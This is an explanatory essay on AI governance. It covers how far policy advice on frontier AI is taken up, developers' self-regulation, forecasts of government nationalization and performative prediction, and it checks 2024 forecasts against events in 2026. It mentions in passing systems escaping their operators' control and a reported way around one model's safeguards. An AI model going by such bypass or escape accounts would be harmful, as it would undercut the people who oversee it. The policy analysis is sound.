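# Whether policy advice on advanced AI will be ignored, and how to make self-regulation attractive to developers

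## Who gives advice on advanced AI, who can act on it, and what being ignored means

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 they include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers and campaigners have published many recommendations on how governments and these companies should manage the risks of such models. The risks range from help with cyberattacks to systems that escape their operators' control. A common objection is that those with the power to act on this advice will not do so. This raises the questions of whether policy advice on advanced AI will be ignored and what would make a developer adopt safety rules that nobody forces on it.

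Self-regulation matters more if governments ignore policy advice, because where a government imposes no safety rules, the public's protection depends on which rules developers find worth adopting. Self-regulation here means rules that developers set for themselves, individually or as a group, without legal compulsion. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Principles to Rules* that the open question was no longer whether governments would regulate frontier AI but how. Two years later, after developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework for the major companies.

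The European Union passed its AI Act in May 2024, which obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Even under such a law, developers settle much of the detail themselves. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, so what developers will do willingly still matters once a law exists.

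### Advisers and addressees

Academics and research institute staff write many of the detailed proposals, often with people from the industry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for the most dangerous models. Its 24 contributors included university researchers, think-tank staff and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They took part as individuals, so the paper's recommendations do not commit their employers.

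Campaign groups put shorter demands to politicians. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to US Senate leaders together with organisations as different as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. Governments and international bodies also commission their own advice. The EU appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted recommendations on the ethics of AI in 2021 (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

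Developers give advice too. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the industry's warnings were growing more urgent and meeting political inaction in Washington. A developer that asks for regulation could adopt much of what it recommends on its own. It may have good reason to wait, because a rule that binds every company does not put the careful one at a disadvantage. It may also favour rules that burden smaller rivals more, a danger Anderljung and colleagues had in mind when they suggested subsidies to limit smaller organisations' compliance costs.

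The recipients of policy advice have different powers. A legislature can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that would never comply voluntarily, but it needs a majority and usually a lot of time. Presidents, ministers and agencies can act faster but have narrower powers. President Biden's executive order of late 2023, for instance, imposed reporting requirements on systems more advanced than any that then existed. Courts decide the cases that parties bring and do not act on general advice. They influence safety mainly by deciding who pays for harm.

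A company's board can order a safety measure next week without outside approval, but the order applies only to that company, and the board answers to investors. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz asked whether anyone trusts companies heading for record stock market listings to regulate themselves when they could be maximising the value of those listings.

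### A ladder of uptake

A policy recommendation is advice that a named actor, such as a legislature, agency or company, should adopt a stated measure. The letter to the Senate qualifies because its signatories ask a named addressee for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits of models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. "AI should be safe" does not qualify, because it doesn't specify who should do what. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with a rule that prescribes a specific testing protocol. An addressee can accept the principle without changing what it does, and an outsider will struggle to show that it hasn't complied.

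Uptake is how far the recipient of a recommendation carries it out. It has six levels: no response, rejection with reasons, delay, dilution, adoption in name, and implementation. To see how they differ, suppose an institute advises a national legislature to require every frontier developer to give an independent testing body access to each new model at least 45 days before release.

No response means the recipient acts as if the advice had never arrived. For example, an institute sends a paper to a committee office, nobody replies or schedules a hearing, and a developer starts selling its next model on schedule.

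If the proposal is rejected, the committee's chair reads it and turns it down in public. The chair might object that 45 days would give developers abroad a lead, or that no testing body has enough staff for the work. The developer still releases the model untested, but the institute knows which argument it has to answer. Senator Ted Cruz gave similar reasons in September 2026 when he blocked a Senate bill with a 45-day access rule, Roll Call reported.

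A legislature can appear to make progress while delaying action, for example by commissioning a study of outside testing or by passing a testing requirement that starts in three years. A delay that long does little damage in many fields, but several generations of AI models may come out in the meantime, and Tallberg and colleagues warn that governance risks being constantly a step behind the technology.

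Dilution produces a real rule, but a weaker one than the institute proposed. The 45 days might become ten, the developer might pick its own tester, or the requirement might cover only models above a size that hardly any model reaches. Not every such change is a loss. A legislature that exempted small companies would depart from the institute's text, but it would act on the concern about burdens that Anderljung and colleagues raise.

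Adoption in name only is harder to spot from outside because the law contains the full 45 days. But the testing body may receive no budget, or a developer may hand over an early version, train the model further and release something the testers never saw. A deadline in days is a very specific rule, and Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but can encourage box-ticking.

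Implementation would mean that testers receive the version the public will get, 45 days before its release, with enough access and staff to examine it properly. Even this would not guarantee safety or show that the advice was good. Anderljung and colleagues point out that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, and that users keep discovering new abilities after release.

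Strictly, then, an addressee ignores advice only when it gives no response. People who complain of being ignored usually mean something broader, because they look at results. After a reasoned refusal, a three-year study or a statute with little force, models reach the public without the testing that the advisers wanted, much as they would if nobody had responded. The letter to the Senate shows how these meanings get mixed. Its signatories welcome the developers' recent promises of transparency as a step forward, but object that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They are complaining that their advice was diluted, since they asked for an obligation and the developers' promises are optional.

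Distinguishing between degrees of being ignored matters because they have different remedies. An adviser who gets no response needs a hearing, while one whose advice is adopted in name only has already won the argument and needs inspectors and a budget. Also, if anything short of full implementation counts as being ignored, then almost all advice on any subject is ignored, and the claim is not specific to AI.

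The ladder's order does not rank results, since full implementation after a year's delay may protect more people than a prompt law without inspectors. Uptake also does not prove influence, because a government that orders outside testing after a serious accident may never have read the institute's paper. Counts of official activity are even weaker evidence. Tallberg and colleagues cite a database of more than 700 national AI policy initiatives from 60 countries and territories, which shows that governments have been active on AI in general, but not that they took anyone's advice on the most capable models.

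The same recommendation can also get further with one recipient than with another. A legislature may reject the 45-day rule while a developer's board adopts it for that company's own models. The rule then survives as self-regulation, and its value depends on what kind of self-regulation it is.

### From company policies to law

Schuett and colleagues count companies' own safety policies, public promises and membership of industry bodies as self-regulation. These differ from one another, and from law, in who writes the rules, who checks compliance and what happens when a company breaks them.

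| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's safety framework | The company, which can also rewrite them | Its own staff, or an auditor it hires | Criticism; loss of trust among customers and employees |
| Joint industry pledge | Several developers together | The members, or a body they fund | Pressure from other members; perhaps expulsion |
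| Government-brokered voluntary commitment | Officials and developers, by negotiation | Whoever the text names, if it names anyone | Political displeasure |
| Supervised self-regulation | Developers, within limits that a public authority sets | The industry, with the authority overseeing it | Penalties from the industry body or the authority |
| Law | A legislature, or an agency acting under a statute | Regulators and courts | Fines, damages, or a ban on selling the product |

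A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 are early examples. To take an invented example, a company could write "we will give outside testers 45 days with every new model" in its framework and delete the sentence a year later.

A joint pledge is more awkward to delete, because other companies have made the same promise and may have planned around it. Developers can already agree on such pledges through industry bodies like the Frontier Model Forum, which some of them use to coordinate their safety practices.

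A government can broker voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a developer to make or keep. Officials call the companies together, negotiate a text and announce it. Examples include the commitments the White House secured in July 2023, those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A ceremony with a president makes a commitment more embarrassing to break, but does not make it enforceable in court.

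Under supervised self-regulation, companies still draft the detailed rules, but a public authority sets the limits, inspects the results and can punish violations. The line between this and ordinary law is blurred. For example, Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin by mandating broad safety principles, let developers work out how to meet them, and have regulators and third parties monitor closely how they do so. Developers would have a legal duty to follow the principles, but they would decide much of what that duty involves.

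Law in the full sense applies even to developers that never agreed to it. It can impose fines after a breach or require a company to get a licence before releasing a model. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

Political scientists use a related distinction between hard law, such as statutes and treaties, and soft law, such as codes of conduct, standards and recommendations. The two distinctions do not match exactly. For example, UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics are soft law, but they are not self-regulation by developers, because governments adopted them.

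The arrangements also build on one another. Anderljung and colleagues observe that regulators often build on voluntary schemes, citing European product safety law, which has relied since the 1980s on technical standards to spell out what its general requirements mean. They nonetheless judge that self-regulation alone will probably be insufficient for frontier models, and Schuett and colleagues agree. Anderljung and colleagues argue for government intervention because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly to people no regulator can reach. Schuett and colleagues start from developers' incentives, which do not fully match the public interest.

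Safety measures take time and reduce a developer's revenue. A developer can't sell a system during 45 days of outside testing, and a rival that skips the tests may win the customers in that time. A safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will usually also block some legitimate requests from paying customers.

Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people other than its developer. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss, and the developer shares it only to the extent that courts, customers or insurers force it to.

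Economists call a cost of this kind a negative externality, meaning that it falls on parties other than the one carrying out the activity. For example, the owner of a factory that pollutes a river compares the price of a filter with the owner's own losses from the dirty water. Those losses may be nothing, so the owner doesn't buy the filter, although the people downstream would gladly have paid for it. An AI developer bears some of the losses itself, since a scandal can drive away its users and staff, so some safety work pays for itself. Beyond that point, Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to push developers towards spending too little on safety. They add that the damage from a frontier system could exceed what its developer can pay, in which case even a court order for full compensation would leave victims with part of the cost.

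Externalities also cross borders, so they affect governments' incentives as well as companies'. Tallberg and colleagues describe the risk of a regulatory race to the bottom, in which states with lighter rules gain a competitive edge in developing AI while the harm spreads to everyone. A legislature weighing the 45-day rule therefore faces a problem similar to the developer's, because its own country would bear the burden of the delay while much of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

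## Predicting what governments will do and recommending what they should do

The incentives behind the 45-day rule suggest that a legislature may well reject it, but they do not settle whether it should. "Congress will reject outside testing" is a descriptive claim, about what an actor will do, while "Congress should require outside testing" is a normative claim, about what an actor should do. Both can be true at once. Votes, interests and past behaviour are evidence for the descriptive claim. The normative claim depends on both facts, such as what testing would achieve, and a view about which results are worth having.

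People confuse predictions with recommendations in both directions. An adviser who thinks a treaty is vital may overrate the chance that states will sign one. Someone else may call a proposal "unrealistic" and take that as proof that it is wrong. The objection is serious if no government could carry the proposal out, for instance because no testing body has the staff. But if governments just don't want to, their reluctance doesn't make the advice wrong, just as the factory owner may be wrong not to buy a filter. Words like "need" and "inevitable" add to the confusion because a speaker can use them to both predict and endorse an event.

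### A forecast of government takeover

In *The Project* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He thinks that people who propose licences for frontier models or safety standards "are making a category error" because they treat AI as a product that companies will go on developing under supervision. He expects the government to treat it more like the atomic bomb. He writes that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive".

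Aschenbrenner expects AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and AI agents to start automating much office work by 2027 or 2028. In his forecast, leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of human intellectual work, is close. The first frightening demonstrations follow, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that breaks into critical computer systems by itself. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. By late 2026, 2027 or 2028 the project is under way, with Congress paying trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading developers "voluntarily" merging their efforts, and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He expects superintelligence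 to follow by 2030.

He does not insist on state ownership. The arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing, or be a joint venture between cloud companies, developers and the government.

His evidence is mostly historical. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid-19 seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income. The government responded more slowly to the prospect of an atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale programme began in December 1941. These cases show that a government can neglect a warning for a long time and then act on a huge scale, but we cannot infer from them how often this happens, because he chose two cases in which the government did act. Deogin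 (2024) points out in *Against Aschenbrenner* that many diseases never led to emergency measures.

Aschenbrenner moves from prediction towards advocacy when he explains why the government will step in. "We will need the government to manage the severe safety challenges of superintelligence," he writes, and he says much the same about espionage, the chain of command and rival states. These claims are about what would serve American security, and they support a prediction only if officials will also recognise the need and act on it. He sometimes supplies this premise, as when he tells libertarian readers that Washington will see superintelligence as a security matter whether they like it or not. Elsewhere he makes recommendations, calling The Project "the only sane one" of the available options and writing, "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better."

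Readers have merged the two claims as well. BlueDot Impact's summary of *The Project* for its course participants says it concludes that a government project is "inevitable and necessary". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later assessment, describes him as calling for the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history.

But advice can follow from a forecast without confusion. Aschenbrenner treats the takeover as fixed and then asks what is still open: when it starts, which allies join, and whether the people in charge are competent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) similarly assumes a single central project and recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, specialised audits, and a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage. These measures closely resemble the safety standards that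 Aschenbrenner dismisses. If his forecast is right, much of the existing work on testing and auditing will have a new audience, and it remains useful in the years before the takeover. The forecast therefore does not fully support the charge of a category error.

### Control without ownership

A rival forecast from 2024, called soft nationalization, holds that the US government will gain control over frontier developers gradually, through a growing set of legal and financial levers, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. Private investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, and companies such as Google and Microsoft have built their long-term plans around it, so a seizure would meet enormous legal and political resistance. The country might also lose its technical lead. The government can meet its security aims without owning the developers. For example, it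 can restrict who uses a model for cyberattacks and still let the developer sell it as an office assistant.

The levers form thirteen groups, most of which run from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring and inspections to officials stationed permanently inside a company. Limits on development range from a requirement to report large training runs to a ban. Financial control can mean a minority stake, a special share with a veto, or a full buyout. In one illustrative scenario, foreign governments hire away top researchers, and the US government restricts where the rest can travel. In another, an AI tool makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and the government buys the company that built it.

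This forecast comes with an explicit disclaimer that it advocates none of these steps. It is meant to help people working on AI safety plan for a government that behaves this way. It separates prediction from advice more clearly than The Project does, but it is also harder to refute, because a list that runs from routine reporting to outright purchase covers almost anything a government might do. A sceptic can also object that the legal and financial obstacles would stop only a moderately worried government. One that believed superintelligence would decide the country's survival would probably find a way round them.

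### Forecasts that change the outcome

Officials and company executives read forecasts of what governments will do and may act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term performativity for the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. This influence can make the prediction more accurate or less accurate. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

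Deogin accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to bring about the dangerous world he describes. The accusation rests on securitisation theory, a school of thought in international relations which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts it. Measures that normally look unthinkable then seem justified. For example, nobody would expect a country to bomb a foreign power station whose fumes kill ten of its citizens a year, but it might well bomb a site that launched a missile and killed five. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of "humanity", and fears that this framing will start a race with China and rule out options such as an international pause. Deogin draws on research by Nathan Sears (2023), who found that international action against threats to all humanity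 tended to fail when great powers treated them as questions of national rivalry.

A commenter on *Against Aschenbrenner* also suspected an attempt to create a narrative "via self-fulfilling prophecy". Another replied that the essays make empirical claims, and that critics who think those claims are wrong should explain why.

That answer is somewhat persuasive, because a forecast can be both performative and accurate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern denied this in 1928, arguing that people's reactions would invalidate any authoritative economic forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that an accurate public forecast is possible in principle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Let ŷ be a published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome once people have reacted to it, both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning that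 a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, its graph must touch the line where outcome equals forecast. At that point R(ŷ) = ŷ, and the forecast comes true after publication.

However, performativity does not excuse exaggeration. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for events that drift towards a forecast, in which the probability after publication is αŷ + (1 − α)p. Here ŷ is the published forecast, p is the probability if nobody had published anything, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the forecast's pull. Suppose, for example, that a takeover has a 30% chance and α is 0.5. An author who announces an 80% chance raises the true chance to 55%, so the forecast is still 25 percentage points too high. Unless α equals 1, the only accurate forecast under this formula is p, which is 30% in this example.

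Forecasting a takeover may also make it less likely. *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* argues that developers who believe the forecast have reasons to prevent it from coming true. They could keep their models just below the level that would alarm the US government, understate what the models can do, or lobby against interference. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* has a second formula for forecasts that make their own outcome less likely, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured. If takeover forecasts followed that formula, calling a takeover certain would move its true probability to 50%.

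A forecaster can avoid much of this by predicting what will happen under each possible government decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates the idea with Covid-19. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of many infections above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast leads to distancing and few infections, while a low one leads to no distancing and many infections, so no single forecast can be right. The 1954 proof does not help, because the officials' response jumps at one half. But the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" stays correct after officials act on it.

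For AI, a conditional forecast might compare how likely spies are to steal a model if its developer guards it alone and if intelligence agencies help. Officials could use that comparison without a prediction that a government takeover was coming, but it would not show a developer whether to prepare for one.

When several different forecasts would each come true if published, a forecaster with a large audience makes a normative decision by choosing which one to publish, because that choice determines what happens. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that match the observed frequencies even when the predictions influence events, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

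Aschenbrenner's influence is hard to measure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security problems of a national project, links to his essays in a footnote. This shows that his ideas reached people writing about such a project, but not that they changed government policy. Predictions of inaction can be performative too. If researchers stop drafting testing rules because they think no legislature will ever adopt one, a legislature that changes its mind after an accident will have nothing ready to adopt.

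### Directions for actors who disagree

Advisers can also leave aside what governments will choose. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that superintelligence is coming and ask how this should change the priorities of actors with different values. Suppose a political party currently gives economic equality a weight of X. During a transition to superintelligence, the party should give it a weight of f(X), where the function f depends on the special circumstances of the transition. A socialist and a libertarian would start and end with different weights, but both may have reason to move in the same direction. Bostrom and his coauthors call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map that assigns an arrow to every point.

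Several of the arrows concern safety. A race in which developers neglect precautions could end in a catastrophe that would defeat almost everyone's aims, so actors with very different values all have reason to put more weight on avoiding one. The approach depends on finding such patterns, because if every ideology needed its own answer, f would be just a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues exclude advice that would benefit any one actor but harm them all if everyone followed it, such as telling two rivals to put more effort into attacking each other.

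Aschenbrenner predicts a single outcome, while this method recommends directions of change that the US government, the Chinese government or a company's board could each apply from its current position. These directions are vague because they are general principles, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that concrete policies need further work.

### Whether a full model of politics leaves room for advice

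Economists were arguing about the point of policy advice long before anyone advised governments on AI. Many had written as if the government were a benevolent despot that lacked only instructions. James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize for his work on the economics of politics, took his objection to this habit from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2003). He asked his colleagues to "postulate some model of the state" before they analysed policies (quoted in UBS, *Who was James Buchanan?*). In his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (1986), he allowed that economists might still cautiously suggest changes to the rules of politics. He limited these to rules "predicted to be workable within the politics inhabited by ordinary men and women" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

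Economists who follow this advice fully seem to leave themselves no role as policy advisers. Their models treat policy as endogenous, meaning that it results from the interests and powers of those who make it and is not a free choice open to advice. Jagdish Bhagwati, Richard Brecher and T. N. Srinivasan described this "determinacy paradox" in 1984.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997) explain the paradox in *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?* with a model of budget deficits. A majority of voters that may lose power borrows heavily now, because a future government with different tastes will have to repay the debt. All of the voters would have preferred a balanced-budget rule before they knew which side they would be on. Since the model fully explains the deficit without any role for an economist's opinion, advising the government in the model is pointless.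 In a similar model for AI, a legislature would reject the 45-day rule because much of the benefit goes abroad.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reject four easy solutions. Ignoring politics again would not make governments do what economists advise. Advising the people who write constitutions, as Buchanan's followers do, doesn't solve the problem because those people have interests too. New Jersey's constitution, for example, has a section on bingo games for senior citizens. A model with several equilibria, or stable outcomes, doesn't show that the government has a choice, because only one outcome will happen and the model has merely left out whatever determines which one. Keeping models small doesn't help either, because the deficit model is small and still leaves no room for advice.

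Their solution begins with the adviser. A perfect social scientist might be able to predict what an economist will eat for breakfast, but the economist still has to choose it, and also has to choose what to advise. Advice is worth giving if, in a good model, different advice leads to better or worse results. This usually requires the adviser to know something the recipient doesn't and to share at least some of their goals. Both conditions hold when a friend asks the way to your house, but Saddam Hussein would not have changed Iraq's farm prices just because American economists told him it would be good.

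Advice can then enter the model as information. Suppose a senator will vote for outside testing if its expected benefit exceeds its $10 billion cost. The senator believes that testing has a 0.5% chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected benefit of $5 billion, and votes no. If new evidence raises the senator's estimate to 2%, the expected benefit rises to $20 billion and the senator votes yes. The senator's aims are the same, and the model still determines the vote. The same evidence would not change the vote of a senator who cared only about donations from developers.

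For cases like the second senator's, O'Flaherty and Bhagwati recommend advising citizens instead. Citizens usually know less about policy than officials do, so they have more to learn, and their interests are often closer to the public good that economists say they serve. If enough citizens change their minds, politicians have a reason to act differently. In *Economists as Advisers to Politicians and to Society*, Dixit (1997) thinks this concedes too much. He calls the paradox false because a game reaches its equilibrium only if all the players choose the right strategies, and because single players in politics are often large enough to change the outcome. He argues that advisers can keep advising politicians as long as they account for the political process in their reasoning.

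Neither side concludes that advice is pointless. In a model of self-interested politicians, advice fails when it tells them nothing new or serves ends they do not share. Whether either condition holds depends on the adviser and the recipient.

Advice that politicians do follow can also cause harm if the adviser ignored politics. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) shows how with a two-period model. In the first period, a policy x₁ produces welfare W₁(x₁) and changes the distribution of political power, p₂ = π(x₁). That distribution determines the second period's policy, x₂ = ξ(p₂), which produces welfare W₂(x₂). An adviser who ignores politics looks for the policy at which W₁′(x₁) = 0, where no small change would improve present welfare. The correct condition is W₁′(x₁) + W₂′(x₂) × ξ′(p₂) × π′(x₁) = 0. The added term measures how today's policy affects later welfare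 by shifting power between groups.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is trade unions. Economists often recommend limiting unions' power to raise wages. But workers join unions partly for those wages, so the limits could weaken organizations that have supported democracy and restrained business interests. In Brazil, a strike at a truck factory led to the founding of the Workers' Party, which helped force the military from power. Acemoglu and Robinson advise the most caution about reforms that strengthen groups already dominant. A licensing law that only the largest AI developers could afford might be such a reform, since it could make models safer at first but give those companies more influence over the next law. A government project would raise the problem on a larger scale by joining the leading developers to the security services. Aschenbrenner relies on the constitutional checks that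 already restrain the US military, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

### Ways of forecasting policy

Advice that takes account of politics needs some forecast of how politicians will respond. One starting point is the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in the US Congress become law, so a forecaster would give any single AI bill a low probability and raise it if, say, party leaders supported it. Deciding which past cases are similar is harder. Aschenbrenner's two examples are of sudden action, but one could also cite the lack of peak-hour tolls on New York's Hudson River crossings. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati noted in 1997 that economists had known since at least 1959 that such tolls could make people much better off, but had little idea why nobody had introduced them.

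Forecasters can also list the people who could make or block a decision and work out what each wants. The prediction of soft nationalization rests on the reasoning that the government wants military and technological superiority, so it will choose the measures that secure it with the fewest drawbacks. This method can mislead when a government is divided. In May 2026 the Trump administration pulled back an executive order on frontier models, then issued a slightly different version in June. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

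Scenario exercises describe one possible future in detail. A well-known example is AI 2027, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans for AI fail under close inspection, and described a scenario that assumes the government follows its writers' advice. Such a scenario is itself a form of advice. It can show whether a policy would work, but it isn't evidence that anyone will adopt the policy. Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely. A scenario that needs six steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only a 26% chance of happening.

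*Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* argues that The Project depends on fragile timing. The government has to act late enough for the evidence to be convincing, but early enough to organise a huge programme before the final advance from AGI to superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner thinks could take less than a year.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask about a defined event with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so they can score each forecast. One method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Predictions in essays are rarely specific enough to score this way. Aschenbrenner, for example, writes that the government will be at the helm "one way or another", which is vague enough that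 two judges with the same facts in 2028 could disagree about whether he was right.

### The 2024 forecasts in December 2026

Some of the forecasts are nevertheless specific enough to check. For example, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought that AGI by 2027 was unlikely.

| Forecast made in 2024 | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 (Aschenbrenner) | AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades | Came true |
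| Frightening demonstrations turn AI into a security matter (Aschenbrenner) | Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of its hacking abilities | Came true |
| Officials debate a Manhattan Project for AI around 2026 or 2027 (Aschenbrenner) | A draft Senate bill mentions "potential nationalization" | Partly true, with a year to run |
| Developers merge into a national project by late 2026, 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | They remain separate private companies | Not yet due |
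| Government control grows lever by lever, without ownership (soft nationalization) | Officials have gained early access to models and restricted one | Mostly true, with a reversal |
| Funding may dry up before AGI (*Three Notes*) | Developers are heading for record stock market listings | Has not happened |
| AGI does not arrive by 2027 (Kannegieter) | A year remains | Not yet due, but much of the evidence is out of date |

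Aschenbrenner predicted the government's motives better than its actions. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Reports emerged in June 2026 that the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. By then, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models.

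The June executive order rejected licensing and instead created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to models 30 days before release. The White House accord in September also relied on companies to police themselves.

The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway". Its best evidence is that the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, over a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had already judged the model ready for release. There was no settled procedure for resolving the disagreement, so Amazon's cloud business, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised one. President Trump has also shown interest in the government owning stakes in the leading developers, as it already does in the chipmaker Intel.

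But control has not grown steadily. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order and its reporting requirements. Much of what replaced it is officially voluntary, although some executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access. The soft nationalization forecast also deserves less credit than a narrower one would, because so many different events would have fit it.

*Three Notes* suggests that developers might conceal their progress to avoid a government takeover. Anthropic did the opposite with Mythos, publicising the model's dangerous abilities and offering to work with the government. But one company's openness is weak evidence of what others would do if a takeover looked likely.

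Kannegieter argued in August 2024 that language models could not reason. He cited GPT-4's failure at arithmetic with five-digit numbers and a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. That evidence is now outdated, because models have since proved open conjectures. He also warned that leaders who believe a race for survival will end within a few years could justify almost anything to win it, and this warning does not depend on that evidence.

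The forecast of the Project itself can be checked at the end of 2028. A fair test would be whether the government by then directs the leading developers' main research, decides who may work on it and controls the release of the results. If officials only see new models a few weeks early and companies decide the rest, the forecast will have failed.

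## The argument that safety advice will be ignored, premise by premise

The forecasts of 2024 concerned particular events, such as a government takeover. Many pessimists about AI safety make a more general prediction, that governments and developers will ignore the advice that matters most. Different writers defend different parts of the reasoning, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Following the advice that would most reduce the largest risks would cost powerful actors time, revenue or strategic advantage.
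2. Those actors follow their interests as they see them.
3. They believe that going ahead serves their interests, because firms and states compete, because they doubt the risk, and because the benefits arrive before the harms.
4. Advisers cannot change these interests.
5. Therefore those actors will ignore the advice, unless it already suits them.

Here, "ignore" is used in the broader sense of failing to carry out the advice. The conclusion depends on all four premises, and a premise can hold for one piece of advice but not another.

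### What the advice would cost

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) distinguishes rules about how people use AI, such as in hiring or lending, from limits on developing more capable systems. Governments already regulate uses, and he thinks this can work. A country that limited development would give up far more. It would fall behind in intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning, and would miss out on better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields. By contrast, states that gave up nuclear weapons lost only a means of mass destruction. Opponents of a limit on AI would include cancer doctors, farmers and teachers, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely.

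A country that did accept limits would also struggle to check whether its rivals were keeping to them. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it in seconds. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The largest training runs need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are harder to hide. An article in Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, points out that governments could regulate this hardware because inspectors can examine it.

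Plenty of safety advice is inexpensive to follow, though, and some of it is profitable. A developer that guards its models against theft protects its most valuable property. Koonin himself recommends that developers keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and let a government body see them in confidence. Premise 1 avoids these counterexamples by covering only advice that would greatly reduce the largest risks. But it is hard to tell which advice that is. Inexpensive records might reveal that a model is too dangerous to release. They would then prevent a disaster if the developer held the model back, but holding it back would be expensive.

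### Interests, beliefs and votes

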